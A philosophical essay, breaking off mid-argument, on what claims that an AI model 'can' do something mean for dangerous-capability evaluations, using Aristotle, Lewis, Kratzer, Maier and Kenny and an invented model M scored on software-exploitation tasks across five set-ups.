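# What it means to say an AI model is able to do something: time, circumstances and capability evaluations

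## What it means to say that a model can do something

A capability claim is a statement that an AI model can or cannot perform some task, such as translating a contract or writing a program that breaks into another program. Like everyday remarks about people ("she can swim", "he is able to drive"), it is an ability claim, a statement of the form "S is able to do X". Philosophers were studying ability claims long before language models existed. Developers and governments now rely on capability claims when they decide whether to release a model and under what protections. But the same model may fail a task in one set-up and succeed at it in another on the same afternoon, so saying only that it "can" or "cannot" do the task leaves much undecided.

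### Models and their surroundings

The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which produce text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The core of such a model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and gives a score to every token in the model's vocabulary. A sampling procedure uses the scores to pick the next token and adds it to the list, and the function runs again. The *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what this function computes. Training sets their values, which then stay the same until someone trains the model further.

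A *prompt* is the text that goes into the model. Rewording it doesn't change the weights but can change the results a great deal. A model that gets a problem wrong when asked only for the answer may get it right when given a few worked examples or asked to reason step by step. *Scaffolding* is software around the model that gives it tools, memory or repeated attempts, also without changing the weights. A simple scaffold might run a program the model has written and return the error message so the model can fix the program.

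*Fine-tuning* changes the model's weights. The developer, or anyone else with enough access, trains the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as solved problems of one type.

Commercial models also come with safeguards. Some are in the weights, because developers train models to decline certain requests. Others are separate programs, such as filters that screen a user's message before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the user. For testing, some developers keep a *helpful-only* version, trained to follow requests but not to refuse harmful ones. Without it, a test of a dangerous task may produce little besides refusals.

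The boundary between a model and its surroundings is partly a matter of convention. A common choice, which fits how engineers talk, is to identify the model with its architecture (the layout of a function) and its weights (the numbers in that function), and to count everything else as *circumstances*, including the prompt, tools, number of attempts, filters and users. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) draws nearly the same line. It counts a system's architecture, parameters, name and version, and whether it is a fine-tuned variant, as its "identity conditions". It counts the means of access, settings, auxiliary tools, budget and hardware as its "operational context". On this convention a fine-tuned model is strictly speaking a new model, although people usually keep using the old name.

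### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can and cannot do. Developers and regulators use these tests to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, as Carro and colleagues note, while businesses use them to see whether it could automate particular tasks. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a system can do tasks that could lead to serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the usual subjects: cyber attacks, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research itself, and unconstrained autonomy.

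The practice is only a few years old. According to the short history in *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common evaluation framework, Shevlane and colleagues set out a scheme for evaluating extreme risks. Phuong and colleagues then turned this into tests of cyber skills, self-proliferation (roughly, a model spreading copies of itself) and self-reasoning. METR, an independent evaluator, gives AI agents realistic tasks to complete on their own. Developers publish results from their own adversarial testing in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model.

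Developers and regulators act on the results of capability evaluations. A company that concludes its model cannot help anyone make a weapon may release it with light protections. If the company concludes that it can, or cannot tell, it has reason to add filters, restrict access, guard the weights more closely or hold the model back. Safety frameworks, in which developers set out what they will do when a model reaches a given level of capability, may also contain rules on how hard evaluators must try to draw that capability out. Regulators use the same evidence to see where they may need to intervene, and the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several provisions.

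The claim that matters most for a release is usually a negative one, that the model cannot do something, and negative claims are harder to establish. One success shows that the model succeeded at least once, whereas a run of failures may reflect a bad prompt or a missing tool. The Singapore document says that present tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could produce. It also says that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all warned in 2025 that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in some of their models on the basis of their evaluations. These warnings are weaker than a claim that the models have those capabilities.

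### The form of an ability claim

Written out in full, an ability claim has five places to fill:

*S, at time t, in circumstances C, is able to do X at time t′.*

S is the person or model, and X is the deed. The time t is when S has the ability, and t′ is when S would do the deed. The two times often coincide, so everyday speech seldom separates them, but they can differ. In *Actualism Has Control Issues*, Cohen and Timmerman describe a doctor, Suzy, and her patient, Sid. At t0 she can cure Sid completely by giving him one shot of a drug at t1 and another at t2. Two shots of a weaker drug would cure him partially, and if he gets only a single shot, or one of each drug, he dies. Suppose Suzy does nothing at t1. She is then no longer able to complete the cure at t2, although at t0 she was able to. Both statements about her ability have the same t′, which is t2, but they have different values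 of t.

PhilPapers' *Actualism and possibilism in ethics*, which summarizes the debate this case comes from, gives a definition that includes both dates. As of t, S can do X at t′ if some schedule of intentions is available to S from t onwards such that S would do X at t′ if S's intentions followed it. It is doubtful that anything in a language model corresponds to a schedule of intentions, but the two dates are still useful because an official who approves a release in March has to think about what people will be able to get from the model in December.

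The circumstances also need to be stated, which is easy to overlook because context often makes them clear. As Kittle (2022) points out in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, someone who says "I can play tennis" usually means on a regulation court in good weather, so being unable to play in a sandstorm does not make the claim false. Kittle argues that combining "is able to" with an action type such as "playing tennis" does not pick out a useful ability until one adds the circumstances for assessing it. Those circumstances may be hypothetical. Even on a calm day, one can ask whether someone can play tennis in a sandstorm, which means asking how she would do in one.

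Tennis players share an understanding of normal conditions. There is no comparable understanding for language models, yet writers still leave the places empty. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used a language model to review 18,574 papers, most of them published between January 2022 and April 2026, that tested such models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a class instead of the model tested, which leaves S unfilled. Of the papers whose full text they could process, 18.4% gave the date of the test. Some recent models have a reasoning mode, which users can often switch on or off, in which they generate a long chain of working before the answer. Of 524 full texts on such models, 111 (21.2%) reported which setting the researchers had used, compared with 2.2% of abstracts.

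Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with a made-up clinical study. It tests GPT-4o mini, a small and by 2026 rather old model, with a bare prompt and no reasoning mode, tools or web search. The abstract reports that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper headline turns this into "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". Each step is understandable, but the description of what the researchers tested has been lost. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they did not rerun any of the studies, so they do not know how many of the conclusions would change with a newer model or a better set-up. Publication in a leading journal seems to help with only some of these omissions. They cite an audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers from top-decile journals, in which 96.9% named the model version, about half gave the date and the exact prompt, and 6.3% reported whether the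 model had web access.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under it, developers should describe the prompts and how they designed them, the sampling settings, the tools, the scaffolding, any fine-tuning and the resource limits. If the evaluators used no tools or no scaffolding, they should say so, because readers otherwise can't tell whether these were absent or just not mentioned. Most of these items belong to C, but fine-tuning belongs to S if one identifies a model with its weights.

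### General and specific ability

Some ability claims deliberately leave the circumstances unspecified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and ball. Nothing prevents her from serving, so she has the *specific ability* to serve, meaning she is in a position to do it here and now. A second player has the same training but has no racquet and is miles from any court. She is still able to serve in one sense, since she has done it many times and hasn't forgotten how. She has the *general ability* but lacks the specific one.

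Ordinary English uses the same words for both. The philosopher J. L. Austin, whom Kittle quotes, heard three uses of "can": that someone has the ability, that he has the chance, and that he "really actually fully can here and now", having both. Claims also differ in whether the act has a date. *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) contrasts "Louise is able to pick Roger up from work today" with "Mary can touch her nose with her tongue". Only Louise's act has a date, and someone who asked on which day Mary can touch her nose would have misunderstood the remark. So t′ is rightly blank in a general claim. The date t still matters, because Mary might lose the ability, as the tennis player might after an injury.

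Language models have both general and specific abilities. If a model's weights are on a disk in a locked room, with no computer running them, the model cannot write a limerick for anyone today, yet its developer might truthfully say that it writes good ones. A security officer deciding how well to lock the room needs to know about that general ability, while a customer who wants a limerick by noon needs the specific one.

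Philosophers disagree about whether general or specific ability is more basic. On one view, general ability is basic, and a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity. On another, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Maier, having a general ability is just having the specific ability under a certain range of circumstances. In practice, evaluators start closer to Maier's view, because they can only observe a model in particular set-ups and have to infer from those what it can do in general. If the set-ups are poorly chosen, the inference will be unreliable.

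### Simple and intentional ability

Alfred Mele distinguishes three kinds of ability in *Agents' abilities*. A player who throws a fair die and gets a six had the *simple ability* to get a six, because she did get one. She lacked the *intentional ability* to get a six, which takes some control over the result, because nothing she did made a six more likely than a two. The third kind is still more reliable, and a person needs it in order to promise to do something.

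The difference is clearest before the attempt. In an example from Mandelkern and colleagues, Susie, a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard, begs to take her parent's turn, saying she can hit the bullseye on this throw. It is possible that she will hit it, but few people would agree that she is able to. How much control an intentional ability requires is contested, and the line may be gradual, with many degrees between Susie and a professional.

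The extreme case for a model is a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. It could produce any text, including a working attack on a bank. If the attack is 200 tokens long, the chance of producing exactly that text in one run is 1 in 50,000²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁹⁴⁰. If the program ever did produce it, it would have had the simple ability to write it, but this would not matter to anyone assessing risk. Evaluators want to know about something closer to intentional ability. The usual way to explain control in people is through trying (on the conditional analysis, roughly, S is able to do X if S would do X on trying), but it is hard to say what trying would be in a model. Evaluators can begin without settling that question by checking whether the model succeeds across many different items and more often than chance would allow.

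### From a task to a test

A description of a skill, such as "finding and exploiting flaws in software", cannot be run as a test, so an evaluator has to decide which situations give the model an occasion to use the skill and what will count as having done so. Philosophers who write about model evaluation call this pair of decisions an *operationalisation construct*. It yields a set of test items and a *success condition* for each.

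In a test of two-digit addition, each item is a pair of numbers, such as 23 and 34, and the success condition is that the output equals their sum. The evaluator also needs a rule for turning each item into a prompt, such as the template "What is 23 + 34?" with the numbers replaced each time. The template is part of the circumstances, and changing it may change the score even when the items and the success condition stay the same. A *metric* combines the separate results into one figure, here the share of sums the model gets right. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of items together with such a metric.

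Meeting the success condition is evidence that a model has the ability, but sometimes it is poor evidence. If the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", a model can answer correctly without adding. A model whose training data included the test items and their answers may likewise be repeating memorized answers. New items reveal both problems. If the question becomes 23 + 35, the first model still outputs 57, although the correct answer is 58.

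The other weakness is that the items do not directly test what people care about. Nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps to start an epidemic by having someone try it, so evaluators use stand-ins, such as questions about hazardous knowledge. A high score shows that the model answers those questions well. A claim about epidemics requires further premises about what knowledge an attacker lacks and what else the work involves. *Position* (2025), which calls for a theory of capability behind AI evaluations, argues more generally that evaluators treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means for the benchmark in question.

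### Model M

An example with an invented model, M, and invented scores brings these points together. Evaluators give M 100 tasks. For each task, they plant a flaw in a small test program, and M succeeds if it finds and exploits the flaw, for instance by making the program reveal the contents of a protected file. The developer has set the level of concern at 50 tasks, the score at which it will treat M as dangerous. The evaluators run the same 100 tasks in five set-ups.

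| Set-up | What the evaluators run | Tasks solved out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | M as deployed, with refusals and a filter | 3 |
| B | The helpful-only version of M, with a plain prompt | 22 |
| C | As B, with tools and ten attempts at each task | 48 |
| D | As C, after fine-tuning on 500 worked solutions | 71 |
| E | As D, a year later, with better scaffolding | 83 |

X and the success condition are the same in every row, while the other parts of the claim vary. B has no filter, and its weights differ from A's because the helpful-only version was trained differently. C has the same weights as B, and only the circumstances change. D has new weights. E keeps D's weights but has a later date and includes scaffolding that programmers wrote in the meantime.

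Suppose the developer announces, based on A, that M cannot find and exploit software flaws, and a critic replies, based on D, that it can. They may agree on every measurement. A member of the public who opens the product and asks for an attack is in the situation in row A, while a thief who has copied the weights, and has money and some solved examples, is closer to D. People could also disagree about a single row. In C, a task counts as solved if one attempt in ten succeeds, and someone might ask whether that shows control or luck. But an attacker who can easily check each result may not care about the nine failures. In D, someone might ask whether the 500 solutions taught M the skill or gave it a way to use a skill it already had.

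By the developer's mark, M is able to do the task in rows D and E but not in A, B or C, and the words "is able to" don't determine which row should count.

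## Ability at a time

Model M produces nothing between test runs, but most people would say that it can still solve the tasks it solved an hour ago. Some Greek philosophers of the fourth century BC apparently denied that anything keeps an ability while idle. Aristotle, in reply, introduced much of what later philosophers have said about being able to do something at a particular moment.

### The Megarians and Aristotle's reply

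In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle says that the Megarians, a loose group of philosophers who followed Euclides of Megara, held that a thing can do something only while it is doing it. On this view, a man who stops building can no longer build.

Aristotle replies that, on the Megarian view, a man stops being a builder whenever he puts down his tools, because being a builder means being able to build. But people acquire an art by learning it and lose it through forgetting, an accident or the passage of time. None of these has happened to a builder who takes a break, and he can start again at once. The Megarians would have to explain how he got the art back without a lesson. They would also have to accept that people go blind many times a day, since a person who is not seeing anything would lack sight. And if a seated man cannot stand up, he will sit for ever, so the view rules out change.

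Aristotle rejects the Megarian view and proposes instead that a thing is capable of doing something if nothing impossible is involved in its actually doing it. By this test, the idle builder keeps his art, but the test is so easy to pass that even the program that picks tokens at random counts as able to produce any text.

The argument about sitting is weaker than the one about the builder. A Megarian could say that a man seated at noon cannot stand at noon but can at one o'clock, when he is standing. Steinkrüger and Duncombe (2024), in *The Megaric Possibility Paradox*, examine a defence of this kind by the scholar Makin, which has two premises. The first is that nobody can change the present, so someone who is not standing at noon lacks, at noon, the ability to stand at noon. The second is that every ability belongs to a single moment, so a person can have the ability to stand at noon only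 at noon. Steinkrüger and Duncombe find the second premise implausible, because a person seems to use the same ability to eat at lunch and at dinner. Likewise, the builder seems to use the same art before and after his break.

Nicolai Hartmann defended the Megarians in 1938 with an argument about conditions rather than dates. A builder without work still has his art, but building also takes a site, materials, workers and a contract. Hartmann called it a *partial possibility* when some of the necessary conditions hold and a *total possibility* when all of them do. He thought that once they all hold, the building goes ahead, so in the total sense a builder can build only when he is building. Steinkrüger and Duncombe report a similar argument from Beere about a piece of wood that cannot burn because it is at the bottom of the ocean. On land it still cannot burn without a fire, and the fire must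 also be close enough. We can keep naming missing conditions until the wood is burning.

The same thing happens with a language model if we specify its situation completely, by fixing the weights, the prompt, the tools, the sampling settings and the random numbers used in sampling. Apart from small numerical differences between computers, only one output is then possible. The model "can" produce only what it does produce, so the word "can" adds nothing. A useful ability claim therefore has to leave something open, such as the random numbers or the exact wording of the prompt.

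Steinkrüger and Duncombe doubt that the Megarians believed the view, and suggest that it was part of a puzzle. A man whose hand is still will say that he can move it now. But he is not moving it now, so if he did move it now, he would be both moving it and not moving it, which is impossible. The natural reply is that "he is not moving it, but he could be" is consistent, and only "he could be moving it and not moving it at once" is a contradiction. Steinkrüger and Duncombe think this reply is too quick, because the two sides disagree about which facts to hold fixed when asking what is possible.

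### Being able to learn and having learned

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle also distinguishes between ways of being idle. Someone who has never studied grammar is a "knower" in the sense that human beings can acquire knowledge. Someone who has studied it can use the knowledge at will, provided nothing external interferes. Someone who is looking at a letter and recognizing it as an A is using the knowledge at that moment.

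Different kinds of change lead from one of these stages to the next. The untaught person becomes a grammarian through instruction, which Aristotle describes as a change of quality. When the grammarian then uses what she knows, she either doesn't alter or alters in a different sense, and he thinks it absurd to say that building a house alters the builder. He makes the same contrast with a boy and a grown man. One can say of either that he may become a general, but the boy has further to go.

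Language models fit this scheme fairly well, since training and fine-tuning correspond to instruction, and answering a prompt corresponds to use. In one respect, a model's abilities are more like the senses, as Aristotle describes them, than like knowledge. He observes that people can use their knowledge when they wish, but can see only when something visible is in front of them. Similarly, a model does nothing until a person or a program gives it an input.

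The contemporary philosopher Barbara Vetter has extended the idea to any number of stages. A person who speaks no Finnish lacks the potentiality to speak it, but she has the potentiality to acquire that potentiality by learning the language. Vetter calls this an *iterated potentiality*. She uses the notion to define possibility in general, so that something is possible if anything has, had or will have an iterated potentiality for it. This makes the notion too broad for assessing risk, since a network whose weights are still random numbers presumably has an iterated potentiality to do whatever any trained model with the same architecture does. Someone worried about misuse would need to know how many steps remain, what they cost and who is able to take them.

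Under John Maier's definition of potentiality, the agent must be able to take the steps itself. As Cyr quotes it in *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?*, S has the potentiality to do X if there is a series of actions, each open to S, that would leave S with the general ability to do X. Someone who can go to Mandarin classes and practise has the potentiality to speak Mandarin. A model usually can't take such steps, because other people decide whether to fine-tune it. Unless it had the access to arrange its own training, it would lack the potentiality, in Maier's sense, to do what fine-tuning would enable it to do. It could still have an iterated potentiality in Vetter's sense.

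### The date of the ability and the date of the deed

Stating both dates in an ability claim separates cases that "can" and "cannot" alone do not distinguish. Schwarz, in *General ability as generic ability?*, gives the example of a pianist in a cell without a piano. At noon she is not able to play at noon. Suppose we add that the door will unlock by itself at five and that there is a piano in the corridor. Then at noon she is already able to play at six, since she only has to wait and walk out. Suppose instead that only a guard can open the door and he has not decided whether to do so. Then it is hard to say that at noon she is able to play at six, because the decision is not hers. But if the guard lets her out at five, then at six she will be able to play at six.

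A(t, t′) means "at t, S is able to do X at t′". With the automatic door, A(noon, six) is true. With the guard, A(noon, six) is false, or at least doubtful, and A(six, six) becomes true if he relents. A(noon, noon) is false in both versions. An ability can also disappear before the time of the action. A(t0, t2) was true of the doctor Suzy, but A(t2, t2) was false. According to *Ability and the Past*, nobody except a backward time traveller ever has the specific ability to do otherwise in the past.

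Steinkrüger and Duncombe object to giving an ability two times, one for when someone has it and one for when they use it. Suppose Socrates has, at midnight, the ability to eat lunch at noon, and he does eat lunch at noon. They argue that at midnight he was then actually eating lunch at noon, which either makes no sense or means that his lunch was already inevitable by midnight. The objection seems to confuse having an ability with using it, since Socrates can have the ability from midnight onwards and use it only at noon.

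Models are usually in the position of the pianist with the guard. Before a model can do something new in December, someone may have to write a tool, rent more hardware or collect training examples, and the model controls none of this. So it may be true in March that the model is not able to do X in December, in the sense that it cannot gain the ability by itself. This provides little reassurance if several companies are already working on the tool it needs.

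### General ability and options

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the distinction between general and specific ability to Honoré (1964) and Mele (2003). If general ability is the basic kind, the pianist still has it in her cell and lacks only an opportunity to play, and she regains the specific ability when someone brings in a piano. This explains why she needs no new lessons, just as Aristotle's builder needs none after a break from building.

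General ability can itself look like a pattern over time, though. In an example of Maier's, Rachel speaks Mandarin but cannot do so this afternoon because of novocaine, an obstacle in her own body. According to the encyclopedia, Kadri Vihvelin calls an ability *narrow* if a person has it because of her internal makeup, so that an exact duplicate would have it too. (Two copies of the same weights would presumably share their narrow abilities.) Rachel lacks the narrow ability to speak Mandarin this afternoon, but Vihvelin would still say she has the general ability, because she has the narrow one at most other times.

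Maier bases his whole account on such patterns. He begins with *options*, the actions open to someone in her actual situation. Rachel has the general ability to speak Mandarin if she has the option of speaking it "in a suitable proportion of similar circumstances". Having the option once is not enough. Even a poor basketball player may have the option of sinking a particular free throw, but he would not have it often.

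A later version, in Maier's *Ability, modality, and genericity* (2018), requires that the action is "generally" an option, in the loose sense in which cats generally have four legs. Maier compares two golfers. Tara, a beginner, hits a hole-in-one. Since she did it, it must have been among her options, but it generally isn't, so she lacks the general ability. Gina nearly always sinks a short putt, so she has the general ability even though she sometimes misses. Maier objects that some rival theories would require her never to miss.

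Schwarz objects to accounts that derive general ability from specific ability in this way, in particular to a version by Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan. He argues that if having a general ability meant generally being in a position to exercise it, a pianist who spent most of her life in the cell, without a piano, would not be able to play the piano. Mandelkern and colleagues reply that "generally" applies only to situations in which the external requirements are met. Schwarz sees no independent reason to consider only situations with a piano while holding the pianist's training fixed.

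Maier's account faces the same difficulty. He can say that the relevant circumstances are those with a piano, but then he needs to know what is an external requirement before he can count options. People who treat general ability as basic assume that distinction. Their difficulty is evidence, because we observe a general ability only through what happens on particular occasions.

The disagreement matters for M. Suppose nearly everyone uses M in the set-up of row A, with refusals and a filter. M then produces no working attacks in most circumstances like the present ones. If one simply counted those circumstances, M would lack the general ability to exploit software flaws, even if a thief with the weights could soon get it to solve most of the tasks. Maier could reasonably answer that everyday use is the wrong set of circumstances to consider when the worry is theft, but then which circumstances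 count depends on the purpose of the question. It is also doubtful that a model has options in his sense, because options are things an agent chooses among. Evaluators who borrow his account would therefore have to count set-ups in which the model succeeds instead.

### What "was able to" implies

Evaluators usually report results in the past tense, in which "was able to" sometimes suggests that the action happened. "This morning, Marja was able to swim across the lake" suggests that she swam across it. "In her twenties, Marja was able to swim across the lake" does not, and one can add without contradiction that she always swam in a different lake, as Nadathur does in discussing such a pair.

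The linguist Rajesh Bhatt drew attention to this pattern in his dissertation, *Covert Modality in Non-Finite Contexts* (1999). According to Lahiri's summary in *Modal-Aspect interactions in Bangla*, ability verbs in many languages imply that the action took place when the verb is in the perfective, a form that presents an event as complete. Linguists call this an *actuality entailment*. English uses "was able to" in both cases, but French uses different verb forms. "Luc a pu soulever la valise" means that Luc was able to lift the suitcase and did lift it, so a speaker cannot add that he left it on the floor. "Luc pouvait soulever la valise" leaves open whether he lifted it.

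Bhatt's explanation is that "able" has two senses, roughly "managed to" and "generally manages to". Maier objects that people are able to do many things they never do, such as read a long novel they will never open, and it is hard to see how someone could generally manage to do something she never does. His own account explains ability in terms of options, but people often have options they don't take, so he cannot explain why "a pu" implies that the person did the thing. He leaves this as an unsolved problem.

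Boylan and Schultheis, in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, start from a different observation, that the perfective form presupposes that the person tried. "Luc n'a pas pu soulever la valise" (he was not able to lift the suitcase) suggests that he tried and failed, and even asking whether he was able to lift it suggests an attempt. On the conditional analysis, if Luc was able to lift the suitcase, he would lift it if he tried. Since the perfective presupposes that he did try, it follows that he lifted it. They trace the presupposition to a requirement that the matter be settled by the end of the period in question. If Luc never touched the suitcase, then ordinarily nothing settled whether he would have succeeded. The derivation depends on the conditional analysis, which is contested, but one can accept the observation about trying without it.

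Suppose evaluators report that M "was able to exploit 48 of the 100 programs". As an account of what happened, this is true if M exploited them. Many readers will also take it to mean that M had a standing ability and would succeed again on those programs, and perhaps on others like them. The test log alone doesn't establish that. The evaluators would need to repeat the runs and test M on new programs. French uses different verb forms for these two readings, so a translator would have to choose between them.

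Negative reports are easier to misread. "M was not able to exploit the other 52" suggests that M tried and failed. If M declined the request, or a tool crashed before M ran its first command, M did not try in the ordinary sense. "M did not exploit the other 52" would be accurate in every case, and readers would know to ask why.

### The five set-ups of model M

In row A, M solved 3 tasks, so it was able to solve them in the sense that it did. Many of the other 97 results may be refusals, in which case it would be misleading to say that M "was not able to" solve those tasks. The helpful-only version in row B had different training on refusals, and nobody taught M about software flaws between the two rows.

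The step from B to C mainly gives M an opportunity, like giving the tennis player her racquet. On the day of test D, nobody had written E's scaffolding, so nobody could have got M to complete 83 tasks that day. If general ability is basic, M may already have had the ability and lacked the opportunity for a year. On Maier's account, whether M had the ability that day depends on whether a set-up that nobody had yet built counts as a similar circumstance.

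C falls below the developer's mark of 50 tasks and D above it, and several of these distinctions don't explain why. On the Megarian view, M can solve a task only while it is solving it, in both C and D. M "was able to" solve 48 tasks in C and 71 in D, in the same sense of the phrase. M doesn't obviously lack opportunity in C either, since it already has its tools and ten attempts at each task.

Aristotle's stages do separate C from D. The fine-tuning between them is the kind of change he associates with instruction. On this reading, M in C has only an iterated potentiality to reach the mark, while M in D has the ability. This fits the dates, since M is not able on the day of test C to solve 50 tasks that day, but will be able to after the fine-tuning.

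All this assumes that the 500 worked solutions taught M something. If they only enabled it to use a skill it already had, M in C would be like the trained grammarian who is prevented from using her knowledge. Aristotle had external obstacles in mind, though, whereas M's obstacle would be in its weights. The scores of 48 and 71 are compatible with both explanations.

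## Ability relative to circumstances

Two people can truthfully give opposite answers about an ability even when both dates in the claim are fixed. If someone asks this afternoon whether M can break into a program, a customer using the product may truthfully answer no, while a thief with a copy of the weights truthfully answers yes. Since the 1970s, many philosophers and linguists have explained such cases by treating "can" as short for "can, given certain facts". The customer counts the filter and the refusals among those facts, and the thief does not.

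### Lewis and Kratzer on "can"

The philosopher David Lewis defended this view in a 1976 paper on time travel. In a passage that Mandelkern (2024) quotes in *Week 1*, the opening notes for a seminar on ability, Lewis compares himself with an ape. An ape can't speak Finnish because it has the wrong larynx and nervous system. Lewis has the right ones, so relative to those facts he can speak Finnish. But he has never learned the language, and relative to that further fact he can't. He therefore tells readers not to take him to Helsinki as their interpreter. Both answers are correct. For Lewis, something can happen if it is compatible with certain facts, and the context determines which facts, though sometimes not very precisely.

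The linguist Angelika Kratzer (1977), in *What ‘must’ and ‘can’ must and can mean*, gave a similar account of modal words in general. Given a set of facts, something must happen if it follows logically from them, and can happen if it is compatible with them. Speakers may state the facts, as in "given how little Finnish he knows", but they usually leave the listener to infer them.

Kratzer later added a ranking of possibilities by how well they meet the relevant norms or goals, as Schwarz (2020) explains in *Ability and possibility*. A parent who "can't" come to a party because of the children could physically get there, but only by neglecting them. "Can't" often has this sense when a chatbot responds to a request with "I can't help with that". The sentence is then true because a rule forbids helping, and it doesn't show what the model's weights could produce.

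Philosophers usually state the view in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been:

*S can do X relative to facts F if and only if S does X in some possible world where F holds.*

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls accounts of this form the modal analysis of ability. The conditional analysis is arguably a special case of it, where the relevant world is the one most like ours in which S tries.

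Suppose G contains all the facts in F and some others. Every world where G holds is then a world where F holds, so anything S can do relative to G, S can also do relative to F. Adding facts may therefore remove abilities but never creates them. This is consistent with the fact that giving a model tools often improves its results, because an evaluator who gives M tools replaces the fact that M has none with the fact that it has some. If F includes nothing about tools, the worlds where M has them already count toward what M can do relative to F.

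### Two evaluators and one model

Let X be solving at least 50 of the 100 tasks, which is the developer's level of concern. We assume for now that each row's score is the only result possible in that set-up. M then cannot do X relative to the facts of row A, which include the refusal training and the filter. M also cannot do X relative to the facts of row B or those of row C.

Row D has different weights, so it doesn't count if we hold row C's weights fixed. To count it, we have to hold fixed something less specific, such as the fact that M starts with those weights and someone has 500 worked solutions and enough computing power to train on them. Relative to those facts, M can do X. Row E counts only if we also leave open which scaffolding exists.

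One evaluator, who advises on the public product, writes that M cannot find and exploit software flaws. Another, who advises on protecting the weights, writes that it can. Both are right if the product evaluator is considering the facts in row A and the security evaluator those in row D. They would disagree in substance if the product evaluator also thought that a thief with 500 worked solutions would fail.

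An argument about ability goes wrong if it changes which facts "cannot" is relative to partway through. "M cannot exploit software flaws, and a thief has no use for a model that cannot exploit software flaws, so a thief has no use for M" sounds valid. The first premise is true relative to the facts of row A, but the second is plausible only if "cannot" covers what the thief could get M to do after removing the filter and training M further. Lewis allowed speakers to choose either a smaller or a larger set of facts, but not to switch between them.

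Ordinary ability claims leave facts about the future out of F, as Lewis recognized. Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, imagines that nobody will kill the President next year. Any killing next year would be incompatible with that fact, yet someone with the means and the opportunity can still do it. Similarly, a correct forecast that nobody will use M for an attack would matter a great deal in assessing the risk, but it would not show that M cannot carry one out.

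F can also contain too few facts. Garrett points out that his speaking Finnish is compatible with Trump being President, so by Lewis's test he can speak Finnish relative to that fact, which is absurd. He adds that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it. A defender of the view can answer the second point by including in F the ordinary regularities about how people learn languages. The first point shows that a claim about ability is informative only if F contains enough relevant facts. If F contains only the fact that M's developer has an office in London, then M can, relative to F, do anything that is possible at all. Claims about what a model can do "in principle" are sometimes not much more informative than that.

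### Internal make-up and range of circumstances

Vihvelin's narrow abilities, which exact duplicates share, fit this scheme because for them F contains only facts about S's internal make-up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she contrasts them with *wide* abilities, which depend on both S's make-up and its surroundings. A stolen copy of M's weights may have greater wide abilities than the original because it runs without a filter, or lesser ones if the thief has poor hardware.

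Simon Kittle distinguishes *global* from *local* abilities by how many circumstances an agent can succeed in, so the difference is one of degree. A tennis player who can serve only in light wind, on a well-kept court and with no distractions has a local ability. She has it even when she is nowhere near a court, so it is still a general ability in the sense of the earlier sections.

Everyday claims about ability differ in the range of circumstances they cover. In Schwarz's examples, someone who can recite the first ten digits of π can do so in the morning or the evening and in any weather. Usain Bolt could run 100 metres in under ten seconds, but not right after waking up or eating, and not on an aeroplane. A model's best score on a hard benchmark is often more like Bolt's time. If M solved 48 tasks with one wording of the prompt and about 20 with every other wording, its ability to solve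 48 would be local. This would disappoint a company that wanted a dependable testing tool, but an attacker could get the same result just by learning that wording.

### The lucky darts player

The formula requires success in only one world, and in the mid-1970s Anthony Kenny argued that this makes ability too easy to have. In standard logics of possibility, whatever is actually so is possible (A → ◇A, where ◇ means "possibly"). If ability were a kind of possibility, anyone who did something would be able to do it. But a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. In the text that Mandelkern quotes, Kenny also says that he cannot spell "seize". He guesses between "ei" and "ie", so he gets it right half the time without being able to spell it.

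One reply is to adopt K, the weakest of the standard modal logics, which does not include the principle that what is actual is possible. Mandelkern notes that this option isn't really open to someone who explains "can" by holding facts fixed. Facts are true, so F always holds in the actual world, and whatever S actually does, S does in at least one world where F holds. The principle could fail only if F included something false.

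Kenny accepted that one performance is sometimes enough to show an ability, when the task is hard enough to rule out luck. His example was pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. A working exploit that M wrote from scratch is also unlikely to be the result of luck, but a correct answer to a question with four options could be, as in the "seize" example.

### The card that is red or black

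Kenny's other objection uses a pack of cards, which we may imagine lying face down. He can pick a card that is either red or black, but he can't pick a red one on request, or a black one. The formula leads to a different result:

1. Kenny can pick a card that is red or black.
2. By the formula, there is a world where F holds and he picks a card that is red or black.
3. In that world, the card is red or it is black.
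4. If it is red, there is a world where F holds and he picks a red card, so by the formula he can pick a red card. If it is black, he can pick a black card, by the same reasoning.
5. So he can pick a red card or he can pick a black card.

The premise is true and the conclusion seems false, so it is natural to suspect the formula. A weaker logic doesn't help, because the inference uses the principle ◇(A ∨ B) → (◇A ∨ ◇B), which is provable even in K.

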